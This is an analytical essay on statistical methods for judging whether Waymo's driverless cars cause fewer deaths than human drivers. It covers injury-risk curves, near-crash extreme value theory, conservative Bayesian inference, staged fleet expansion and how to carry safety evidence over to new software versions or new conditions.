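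Leaving out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault doesn't settle the question either. If Waymo caused neither crash, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes it causes is 1.10 per 100 million miles. Human drivers would cause fatal crashes at that rate only if exactly one driver were to blame for each. Pedestrians and others cause some fatal crashes, so the human rate is probably lower, and a Waymo record of causing none would then fall a little short of the 95% standard.

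Some readers will want a probability instead of a bound. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, represent beliefs about an event rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over possible rates that has a simple rule for adding new data. In the simplest version of their model, with m deaths expected at the benchmark rate and two observed:

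probability that the rate is below the benchmark = 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m)

With m = 2.96, the answer is 79%. If the calculation starts instead from the belief that all death rates are equally likely, the answer drops to 57%. The starting belief makes a large difference because two deaths are so little evidence.

### A fixed ratio of injuries to deaths

The simplest way to estimate fatal crashes from injury crashes is to assume a constant ratio between them. NHTSA's 2024 totals, adjusted to include injury crashes not reported to the police, show about one fatal crash for every 69 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would correspond to 2.7 fatal crashes, close to the two that occurred.

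The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the national ratio doesn't work even for human drivers in these cities. It gives 15 fatal crashes for the 1,024 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, more than three times the 4.5 implied by the national rate. The more likely explanation is that city traffic is slow, so a smaller share of injury crashes are fatal than nationally, though these streets might instead be far deadlier than average.

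A local ratio would deal with that problem. If the fleet and human drivers have the same ratio of fatal to injury crashes in the same places, both kinds of crash fall by the same percentage:

fleet's expected fatal crashes = human drivers' expected fatal crashes × rate ratio for injury crashes

The predicted number of fatal crashes depends on which injury crashes one uses. Waymo's 82% reduction in all injury crashes predicts 0.8 fatal crashes, and its 95% reduction in crashes with a serious or fatal injury predicts 0.23. The chance of two or more fatal crashes would be 19% in the first case and 2% in the second. The record therefore fits the smaller reduction better, although both predictions start from a rough estimate of 4.5 fatal crashes with no reduction.

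The ratio of serious to minor crashes also differs between Waymo and human drivers. About 5.7% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers involve a serious or fatal injury. At that share, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about 10 such crashes, but the published figures imply only three. If the shares were equal, the chance of three or fewer would be less than 1%. Waymo's injury crashes thus appear to be milder on average, which undermines the assumption of a fixed ratio.

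Counts of all crashes are even less useful for estimating deaths. The L.A. Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew. There were another 186 in 2026 by early October, of which 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. The death rate in ordinary police-reported crashes is a poor guide to how many deaths to expect from crashes like these.

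### Injury risk at a given speed

Injury-risk curves use more information about each crash. A curve of this kind gives the probability of death, or of a serious injury, at a given collision speed for a given type of crash. A common form is:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × speed)))

Researchers choose a and b to fit past crashes. A fleet's expected number of deaths is the sum of these probabilities over all its crashes, including those in which nobody died.

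An incident in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how the method would work. A child ran into the road in front of a Waymo car, which slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The child had minor injuries. Waymo calculated that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026).

Suppose a curve for pedestrians gives a 10% risk of death at 25 mph and a 50% risk at 40 mph. These numbers are illustrative, and a curve for children would differ. The same curve would give a risk of 0.7% at 6 mph and 2.2% at 14 mph, so the lower speed would have cut the risk of death by about two-thirds. One can estimate this reduction without waiting for deaths to occur. But the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver, so the size of the benefit depends on that model.

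For crashes between vehicles, the usual input is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. Waymo estimates it from its sensor data and reports that 41% of its collisions had a delta-V below 1 mph. Such collisions almost never kill anyone, so a method that gives every crash the same weight would overstate the danger. Waymo says nobody can yet estimate with much certainty what share of human drivers' collisions fall below 1 mph.

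The delta-V figures leave out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Two of the three people killed in crashes involving Waymo cars were a motorcyclist and a pedestrian, and in both cases another car also hit them. In the Tempe crash, a curve applied to the speed of the impact between the motorcycle and the Waymo car would miss the danger of falling into the path of the next car. To include that danger, the analyst would have to model the whole sequence.

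Simulation is another way to study such sequences. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is useful evidence that the software avoids many of the mistakes that kill people today. However, the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so the results cover deaths the software might prevent but not deaths it might add in crashes that no human driver would have caused. The results also depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the car and the other road users.

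### Near-crashes and extreme value theory

A fleet has many more near-crashes than crashes. Researchers can use the near-crashes to estimate how often collisions would occur by applying extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of water levels. Åsljung and colleagues (2017) applied it to near-crashes of road vehicles and found that the estimated collision rate depends on how one measures closeness to a collision.

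One measure is time to collision, the time left before impact if neither road user changes course or speed. An analyst picks a threshold, such as 1 second, and records how far below it each near-crash goes. For a high enough threshold, theory says these excesses should approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This gives the formula:

collision rate = near-crash rate × (1 + ξ × d / σ)^(−1/ξ)

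Here d is the distance from the threshold to an actual collision (1 second in this example), σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and ξ determines how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer as their size increases. When ξ is zero, the expression after the near-crash rate becomes exp(−d / σ).

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near-crashes per million miles and σ is 0.2 seconds. The table shows the collision rate for several values of ξ.

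| ξ | Share of near-crashes that become collisions | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.73% | 17.3 |

Changing ξ from −0.1 to 0.1 makes the estimate almost 18 times as high, and at −0.2 the model implies that the fleet will never crash. With 100 near-crashes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is hardly small enough to distinguish between these cases. With 10,000 near-crashes, which a large fleet could collect quickly, the standard error is about 0.01.

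More data won't help if near-crashes and crashes have different causes. The formula treats a collision as a near-crash that went slightly further, which is reasonable for a car that tends to brake a little late. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all doesn't brake, and few near-crashes may precede its crashes. If 9,999 of the 10,000 near-crashes come from late braking, the fitted curve will describe late braking rather than failed detection.

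The choice of measure can also hide danger. If a car follows a few feet behind another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the cars would still crash if the one in front stopped suddenly. The formula also gives only a rate of collisions, so estimating deaths still requires an injury-risk curve or a ratio, with the problems already described.

### Rare but severe failures

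All these methods assume a known severity mix, meaning the share of crashes at each level of harm. A ratio takes the mix from past crashes, a risk curve needs a representative set of collision speeds, and extreme value theory extends a pattern from mild events to severe ones. An automated system could break this assumption by preventing most ordinary crashes while causing a rare kind that is far more deadly.

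Suppose human drivers have 400 injury crashes and 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet has 80% fewer ordinary injury crashes and 80% fewer deaths from them, or 80 crashes and 0.22 deaths. It also has a fault that causes one crash, with one death, every 100 million miles.

| Per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet without the fault | Fleet with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 400 | 80 | 81 |
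| Deaths | 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

The fault hardly changes the injury statistics, but it makes the fleet deadlier than human drivers. It would have a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 271.3 million miles. If it occurred half as often, that chance would be 74%, and the fleet would still lose most of its advantage over human drivers in preventing deaths. A separate estimate is needed for how often conditions new to the fleet might cause such failures.

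Waymo gives a sensible reason for pooling deaths with serious injuries. If a system produced mostly fatal crashes and few serious injuries, counting only the serious injuries would make it look much safer than it was. But the pooled count doesn't show how many crashes were fatal. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over Waymo's mileage, perhaps 4.5 of them fatal. A fleet with nine fatal crashes and no other serious ones over that mileage would have twice as many fatal crashes as human drivers and still report an 84% reduction in the pooled category.

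By Waymo's definitions, both fatal crashes in its mileage should be among the three in its pooled count, which would leave one with a serious injury and no death. If 8% of such crashes are normally fatal, the chance that at least two of three would be fatal is about 2%. This is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny and the pattern is only visible in hindsight, and other vehicles did most of the harm in both crashes. But it is a reason not to assume that the 95% reduction in the pooled category applies to deaths.

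Waymo's reductions also vary by type of crash. Its cars had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would be expected to have 241. They had nine head-on airbag crashes, against an expected 13, and 19 secondary ones, which follow an earlier collision, against an expected 30. Neither of the last two reductions is statistically significant. Head-on and secondary crashes make up about 35% of Waymo's airbag crashes but 10% of human drivers'. If head-on crashes are deadlier than most, as their closing speeds would suggest, deaths could fall by less than airbag crashes do.

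One crash in October 2025 came close to being much worse. A routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

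Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways and crashes without contact, so it would not have counted a death in the pickup truck against the company, even though the Waymo car's mistake helped cause the crash. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California has since banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents, and that the company has suspended freeway driving everywhere. Neither the ban nor the injury results for surface streets can show whether the cars are deadlier or safer than human drivers on freeways.

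### Whether the injury data are enough

When Waymo's fleet had driven about 100 million driverless miles, Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that its results resembled those of a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment is clearly working. Michael Barnard summarizes and disputes this argument in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*. Barnard accepts that the injury results are promising but says that it will take billions of miles, in more varied places and weather, to be confident about deaths. Koopman, who criticized Tesla's comparisons, also considers the question of deaths open.

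Several things support Slotkin. The reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries is at least 85% even at the low end of its confidence interval, and someone who wants to prevent such crashes doesn't need to wait for a separate result on deaths. Waymo also points out that its software doesn't drink, get distracted or speed, and these are leading causes of fatal crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, 48 times from behind.

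The analogy with a trial is weaker for deaths. Researchers who stop a trial early follow rules they set beforehand, for an outcome they also chose beforehand. If that outcome is death, serious injury is only a surrogate, meaning something easier to measure that usually rises and falls with it. Doctors have learned to be careful with surrogates, because some drugs have corrected irregular heartbeats and still increased deaths. Serious injuries are a much better surrogate than most, since the same impacts cause both injuries and deaths, but they could still mislead, as the example of the rare fault shows.

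Barnard's figure of "billions" of miles is too pessimistic if the cars are much safer. About 580 million miles would be enough to detect an 80% reduction in deaths, if the fleet had no more than two deaths over that distance. Barnard's point about variety is stronger, because more miles on the same streets would be weak evidence about deaths on freeways or in snow.

Waymo's cars are probably in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where they now operate. The main evidence is the large fall in serious injuries and the absence of the usual human failings, since the death count alone is compatible with no improvement. If the Dallas death and the miles driven there are added to the record, the fleet will have had three deaths, and the mileage needed to support the simplest claim, that its death rate is no higher than the national average, will rise to 711 million. At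 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total about two years after June 2026 if nobody else dies in a crash involving one of its cars.

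## Adding evidence gathered before the driving

Engineers review a driverless car's design, check parts of its software and test it in simulation and on closed tracks before it carries its first passenger. Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure of 275 million death-free miles without taking any of this work into account. Strigini considers that unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle "without abundant precautions".

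Bayesian inference can combine such earlier evidence with the road miles. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate before the driving. The analyst then multiplies each probability by the chance that a car with that rate would produce the observed record, and rescales the results to total 100%. These new probabilities are the posterior. Unlike an upper confidence bound, the posterior gives the probability that this particular car meets the claim. But it depends on the prior, and more heavily when there are fewer deaths.

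### Why an ordinary prior is risky

Analysts often choose a standard curve as the prior because it looks neutral or makes the mathematics easy. Two common choices are the uniform prior, which treats every probability of a death per mile as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low and very high values. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) compare how many miles each prior requires for 95% confidence. The table adds exact figures for a record with no deaths.

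| Deaths observed | Claimed limit per 100 million miles | Miles with uniform prior | Miles with Jeffreys prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 176 million | 36% |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 948 million | 18% |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 1% |

The choice between the two curves hardly matters after 43 deaths, but with no deaths it changes the number of miles required by 99 million, even though both curves are supposed to represent near-ignorance.

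A curve fitted to a real belief can be worse. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate, and picks an exponential curve that matches this. On that curve, the chance that the car's death rate exceeds a given level falls by a factor of ten each time the level rises by a hundredth of the human rate. The chance that the car is deadlier than human drivers is therefore 1 in 10^100 before it has driven a mile. The assessor never said how bad the car might be if the 10% doubt was justified, so this absurdly optimistic figure comes from the choice of curve.

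### The conservative calculation

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only part of a prior from the assessor. It then finds the lowest probability that any complete prior consistent with that part gives to the claim.

In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor names an engineering goal ε, which is a very low death rate that the developers aimed for, and a prior confidence θ that the car has achieved it. The claim is that the death rate is no higher than some less demanding limit p, such as the human rate. After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts all its probability on two rates:

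- The θ goes on ε itself. The claim is true at any rate up to ε, but a clean record is least likely at the highest of these rates, so placing the belief there gives it the least support.
- The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. The claim is false there, and of all the rates that make it false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean record.

No probability goes between ε and p, since that would help the claim. The posterior is then

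probability of the claim = θ × exp(−ε × n) / (θ × exp(−ε × n) + (1 − θ) × exp(−p × n))

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for the miles gives

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

To match human drivers, p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the goal is to be 100 times safer than that, ε is 0.0109 in the same units, and p − ε is about 1.079. At 95% confidence, c / (1 − c) is 19.

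With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19 / 9) = 0.747. Dividing by 1.079 per hundred million miles gives 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(19 × 9) = 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

| Prior confidence θ in the goal | Death-free miles for 95% confidence in human parity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

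Someone who thinks, before any driving, that the goal is as likely as not to have been met needs almost the same mileage as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no miles to reach the 95% target.

The 69 million miles are weak evidence by themselves, because a car with a death rate just above that of human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death. The assessor was already 90% confident before the driving, which raised that confidence to 95%.

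The required mileage depends much less on how ambitious the goal is than on the confidence in it. With θ = 0.9, a goal of 90% fewer deaths than human drivers raises the requirement from 69 million to 76 million miles, and a goal of 80% fewer raises it to 86 million. A modest goal is easier to believe in, so an assessor would usually do better to choose one and defend it well, although the goal also limits what the company can ever claim.

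### No claim beyond the goal

An assessor who is 90% sure that the rate is below ε has not specified how far below. If the company then claims that the rate is at most ε/2, the least favourable prior can put the whole 90% between ε/2 and ε, where the claim is false. The posterior probability of the claim is then zero after any number of miles.

Claims slightly weaker than the goal can be supported, but only with a great many miles. With a goal 100 times safer than human drivers and θ = 0.9, supporting a limit of twice ε takes 6.9 billion miles without a death, about half of what the classical formula requires. Supporting a limit only 10% above ε takes 69 billion, nearly three times what the classical formula requires for that limit.

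This is logically consistent but becomes hard to accept as the miles accumulate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give the example of a bound of one failure per thousand trips. Even after a billion trips without a failure, the calculation would still treat the system as no better than that bound, a result they call "neither useful nor credible". The remedy in both papers is enough evidence of other kinds to justify belief in a tighter bound.

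### What a death does

When a death occurs, the least favourable prior changes. The θ may move from ε down to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^−15 deaths per mile. If the car is either that safe or worse than claimed, a death is overwhelming evidence that it is worse. The formula for one death becomes

n = (ln(p / lowest rate) + ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)]) / p

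For a claimed limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with θ = 0.9, the two logarithms are 15.2 and 0.75. Dividing their sum by 4.12 gives a requirement of 3.88 billion miles with one death, compared with 186 million miles with none. Zhao and colleagues compare the 3.88 billion with a classical figure of 243 million miles. That figure matches Kalra and Paddock's approximate formula for an easier claim, that a fleet with this death rate is safer than human drivers. The exact classical requirement for a limit of 4.12 per billion, with one death, is 1.15 billion miles.

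The 3.88 billion miles depends heavily on the lower limit set for the fatality rate, which nobody can measure. A rate of 10^−15 means one death in about 300 years of all American driving. Zhao and colleagues justify a limit of this kind by citing hardware failures such as a burst tyre on a highway, but such failures surely cause deaths more often than that. Raising the limit to 10^−12 would cut the requirement to 2.2 billion miles.

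The method also works poorly when there have been many deaths. After 43 deaths, supporting a claim of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles would take 79 billion miles, so the observed rate would have to be one-sixteenth of the claimed rate. Zhao and colleagues defend this as "in the interest of public safety", but 43 deaths are enough for ordinary statistics to work well, and an assessor has little reason to let an extreme prior outweigh the driving record.

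Waymo's record shows how much the result depends on which deaths are counted. Its cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. With the original lowest rate of 10^−15, even an assessor who began 90% sure of the goal would end with less than a one-in-a-billion probability that the fleet matches human drivers. That result is unreasonable, because no software could reduce the risk of a speeding driver hitting stopped traffic to 10^−15 per mile. An assessor who counts every fatal crash involving the cars must therefore use a much higher lowest rate.

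If one counts only deaths that the software caused, Waymo appears to have none. The probability of a rate below 1.09 per 100 million would then be 99.4% for an assessor who started at θ = 0.9, and 67% for one who started at 0.1. (The rate at which human drivers cause deaths is probably below 1.09.)

All these figures assume the car doesn't change. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note that a company may have to redesign the car after a death, which could make the previous miles obsolete.

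### Failures of unknown type and miles that aren't independent

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. A log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad ask whether an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can still reach a cautious conclusion.

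With no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, and every version of the calculation requires the same number of correct decisions. After a single failure, the versions give very different results. If the assessor knows the type of failure but has set a minimum rate only for both types together, no number of further correct decisions can restore 95% confidence. The least favourable prior then includes the belief that a good monitor never fails in that way, so one such failure proves that the monitor is bad.

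Setting a lowest rate for each type separately makes recovery possible, but slow. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. To recover, it then needs roughly 10 trillion more, about a thousand times as many as when the assessor ignores the types. An analysis that looks cautious can therefore be far too optimistic because the log was vague about the types of failure. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the types and reporting the lowest result.

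The sizes of these gaps come from extreme priors, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert a monitor's decisions into crashes per mile. Still, once a fleet has had failures, outsiders need to know what kind they were, which a redacted crash report may not show.

The calculations so far also assume that each mile is independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt this. Failures might come in bursts with long quiet stretches between them, so even a bad system would usually have a long clean record. If the assessor has any such doubt, confidence in a car first rises with death-free miles but eventually falls. By then, a good car with a low but nonzero death rate should have had a death, so the clean record starts to look like a quiet stretch.

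For a system simple enough that it could be free of faults, confidence levels off rather than falling. Someone who is 90% sure that the system has no faults, and gives a 6% probability to failures that cluster, can never be guaranteed a confidence above 0.9 / 0.96, or about 94%.

### Releasing a fleet in stages

A company deciding whether to add cars next month needs to know how likely the fleet is to get through the month safely, and may not need to know the death rate. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to assess that likelihood. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping", in which a little confidence justifies a little driving, and if that driving is safe, it justifies more driving.

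They start with a probability P that the self-driving system will never cause a mishap, meaning whatever event the assessor wants to avoid. If the system isn't perfect, it has some unknown mishap rate q. After a period of safe driving:

probability that the next stage is safe = (P + (1 − P) × exp(−q × (past + next))) / (P + (1 − P) × exp(−q × past))

The assessor uses whichever q gives the lowest answer. That value lies between the extremes, because a very high q would probably have caused a mishap already and a very low one probably won't cause any soon. If P is 90% and the next stage is three times as long as all the driving so far, the lowest answer is 95%. The result depends only on P and the ratio of future to past driving.

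| Prior confidence P that the system is perfect | Further miles permitted per million safe miles, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 million |
| 90% | 3 million |
| 82% | 1 million |
| 72% | 500,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |

With P at 90%, a company that has driven 1 million safe miles can drive 3 million more. If those are also safe, it can drive another 12 million, and two further stages bring its total to 256 million. Each stage carries a risk of up to 5%, but the total risk across all stages can't exceed 10%, because the assessor believes there is a 90% chance that nothing will ever go wrong. The company has no earlier safe driving to support the first million miles, so the case for driving them depends on P alone.

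A growing fleet uses up its permitted miles faster. At a ratio of 5, one year of safe driving by a fixed fleet justifies five more years. If the company adds cars at a constant rate from the start, the same year justifies only about 1.45 more. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs a pilot with five vehicles for two years, then adds ten a month. The period covered by 95% confidence drops to 10 months when the expansion begins. Adding three a month for the first year instead keeps it above 15 months.

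No one could seriously claim a 90% chance that a car driven by machine learning is perfect, so Bishop and colleagues replace perfection with a very low accident rate. They restrict the method to early testing, when the difference is negligible. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants a 90% chance of a test without accidents. That permits a ratio of 3 between new driving and driving already done. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, for a total of 13 car-months. These permit 39 more, or about 4.3 months for a fleet of nine. Treating the low accident rate as perfection is a good approximation for roughly the first 100 car-months.

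A single mishap reduces confidence to zero, since it disproves perfection. This is appropriate early on, because a car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million km has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000 km. It doesn't suit a large fleet, where even very safe cars will eventually have accidents. The method also requires future driving to resemble past driving, and one test car can't sample every region where the fleet will operate.

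This approach also faces an ethical objection. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk at a seminar on testing safety-critical systems, argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, even in the version that starts from a system that is "probably perfect". The talk proposes expanding operation as the safety case grows stronger rather than as miles without incident accumulate. The mathematics can't determine whether the risk is acceptable. A useful test can justify a 5% chance of a scraped bumper but not a 5% chance of killing someone, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

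### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao and colleagues suggest three sources for θ. One is the track record of similar systems, measured as the fraction of those passing the same checks that turned out to be as safe as intended. Driverless cars have no such record. Confirming with 95% confidence that even one earlier system had achieved a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about 100 times Waymo's total.

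Simulation is the second source of evidence. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. Even if the simulator had been perfect, the software unchanged and every mile free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the goal of 0.0109.

Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes are more informative per mile because they concentrate on situations in which people die. The software avoided either all of the crashes or 82% of them, depending on which driver it replaced. That result fits a goal of 80% fewer deaths much better than a goal of 99% fewer. But the reconstructions can't reveal dangerous faults that the software itself introduces, which account for a large part of the remaining 10% of doubt.

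The third source is a separate safety system, simple enough to verify by conventional methods, that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues consider this the most promising source. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about using it in cars on public roads, where hazards can be hard to detect and braking isn't always the right response. Engineers also can't measure how well such a system works without knowing which mistakes the main software makes. Careful verification has failed before. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

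One objection is that θ is a judgement, and the people making it may want the car on the road. Raising θ from 90% to 95% removes the need for any driving. Zhao and colleagues reply that an ordinary prior requires far more judgement, which is hard to see in the resulting curve, whereas their method needs one or two numbers that others can challenge. Strigini adds that confidence after safe driving "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it", whichever method one uses. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews with experts to show the reasoning behind θ, without assuming that a correct value exists. They also recommend repeating the calculation for every value that someone could reasonably defend.

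The reply is a sound defence of the method, but the published evidence doesn't justify starting with 90% confidence that the vehicles meet a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. A regulator who accepted a starting confidence of 50% would require 273 million death-free miles, while one who accepted 90% would require only 69 million. The regulator should therefore ask someone other than the manufacturer to set the starting confidence before the driving begins.

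## Carrying the record over to new software and new places

The calculations so far treat a fleet as one car that never changes and always drives in the same places, but Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many software and hardware releases in five urban areas. A passenger in Atlanta rides with one of those releases, and Atlanta accounts for only 3% of the miles.

### Restarting the count or adding everything

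Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, arguing that if a single line of planning code changes, the old miles no longer count and testing must start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. They imagine a new version that very occasionally makes an odd move, which confuses human drivers and causes an accident. A simulator that predicted the old version's accidents perfectly could still miss this one, because nobody had modelled how people react to that move.

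Engineers can check new perception software by replaying recorded sensor data through it. Recordings are much less useful for testing planning and control, because other road users would have reacted differently if the vehicle had made a different decision.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, hold that any change in the code restarts the mileage count. They propose a small monitor that engineers can verify once and leave alone while the rest of the software changes. The main software has to attach evidence to each move it proposes, such as laser readings that show a clear road ahead, and the monitor checks this evidence before the car acts. But Zhao and colleagues point out that new main software makes different mistakes, so a safety system that caught nearly all of the old ones may catch fewer of the new ones.

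The strict view is safe but would greatly slow software updates. At Waymo's pace, showing that each release matches the human death rate would take about 16 months without a death, and the company couldn't update the software during that time, even to fix a known fault.

Waymo combines nearly all its driverless miles into one record. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total anyway, that splitting the record weakens the statistics, and that studies of automatic braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo uses the combined record to measure the fleet's effect on safety so far, but relies on tests before release to decide whether new software is safe.

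That is a reasonable defence of the pooled figure as a record of past performance. Using it to predict how the next release will perform also assumes that the new software is no worse than the average of earlier versions. A falling crash rate doesn't establish this either. Zhao and colleagues note that a series of releases can improve overall even though some updates make the car worse, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reveal a bad update until failures start to occur.

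### Two versions with two unknown rates

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover positions between these. Their method treats the death rates of versions A and B as separate unknowns. It works equally well if A and B are two cities and the software stays the same.

The assessor starts with confidence θ that A meets the engineering goal ε, and confidence φ that B's death rate is no higher than A's. If neither version has had a death, the least favourable prior contains three cases:

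- A and B both just meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- A and B are both just worse than the claimed limit p, with probability 1 − θ.
- A is almost perfect but B is just worse than the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

Each probability is then multiplied by the chance of a clean record over nA miles on A and nB miles on B:

both good = (θ + φ − 1) × exp(−ε × (nA + nB))

both bad = (1 − θ) × exp(−p × (nA + nB))

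only B bad = (1 − φ) × exp(−p × nB)

confidence in B = both good / (both good + both bad + only B bad)

(The last of the three products treats an almost perfect A as having no deaths at all, which makes no practical difference here.)

Suppose θ is 90%, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, and A has driven 69 million miles without a death. As in the earlier example, that distance is just enough for 95% confidence that A matches human drivers. The table shows how far B must then drive without a death to reach the same confidence.

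| Confidence φ that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues give a figure of around 170 million, slightly below what their formula produces.

Pooling, which adds the miles on A and B together, is the special case in which φ is 100% and the assessor has no doubt about the change. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required, because A's record cannot reduce that doubt. If A is excellent and B is bad, one would still expect A's 69 million clean miles, and only driving B can reveal the problem.

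The 80% row requires more miles than the 69 million needed to assess B from scratch with 90% confidence that it meets the goal, because the two calculations start from different beliefs. The two-version method assumes no direct knowledge of B, only that it is probably no worse than A. If engineers have checked B as thoroughly as A, the assessor can use that evidence directly. In this example, the comparison with A saves miles only when φ is above about 95%.

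Such high confidence is hard to justify. Regression tests, which rerun old problem cases on the new software, and simulation can support it. A company could also point to its previous updates, but it would need 299 in a row that did not make the car worse to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of updates are harmless. Even showing that at least 80% are harmless would take 14. The company would also need to know that each of those updates had been harmless.

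### When more miles on the old version stop helping

More driving by A reduces the miles B needs, but only up to a point. With φ at 80%, B needs 194 million miles if A has never driven and 177 million if A has driven 69 million. B's requirement falls to a minimum of 161 million when A has driven about 360 million miles, then rises by roughly 1 million for every additional 99 million that A drives.

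A's first few hundred million clean miles mainly make it less likely that both versions are bad. Once that possibility is negligible, the remaining doubt is whether B is safe too. A version that only just met the goal would average one death every 9.2 billion miles, so an extremely long clean record suggests that A is even safer than that. The least favourable prior pairs an almost perfect A with a bad B, so under that prior such a record makes B more likely to be bad.

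With φ at 99%, B needs no driving of its own once A has covered 93 million miles, until A passes 14 billion miles and B needs some again. No driverless fleet has driven close to 14 billion miles. B's required mileage also rises again only if the analysis allows A to be almost perfect, with a death rate as low as 10^−15 per mile. For a real fleet, the minimum requirement matters more than this later rise, because it means an assessor who is only 80% sure about an update can't make up for the doubt by driving the old version more.

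### Moving from winter to summer

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) let the assessor hold a direct belief about the new conditions as well. In their example, the car's software and city stay the same, but the seasons change from autumn and winter to spring and summer. They count scenarios (short sequences of traffic events) rather than miles.

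The claim is that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief draws on the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 summer scenarios without a failure give at least 84.4% confidence in the claim. This confidence rises to about 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

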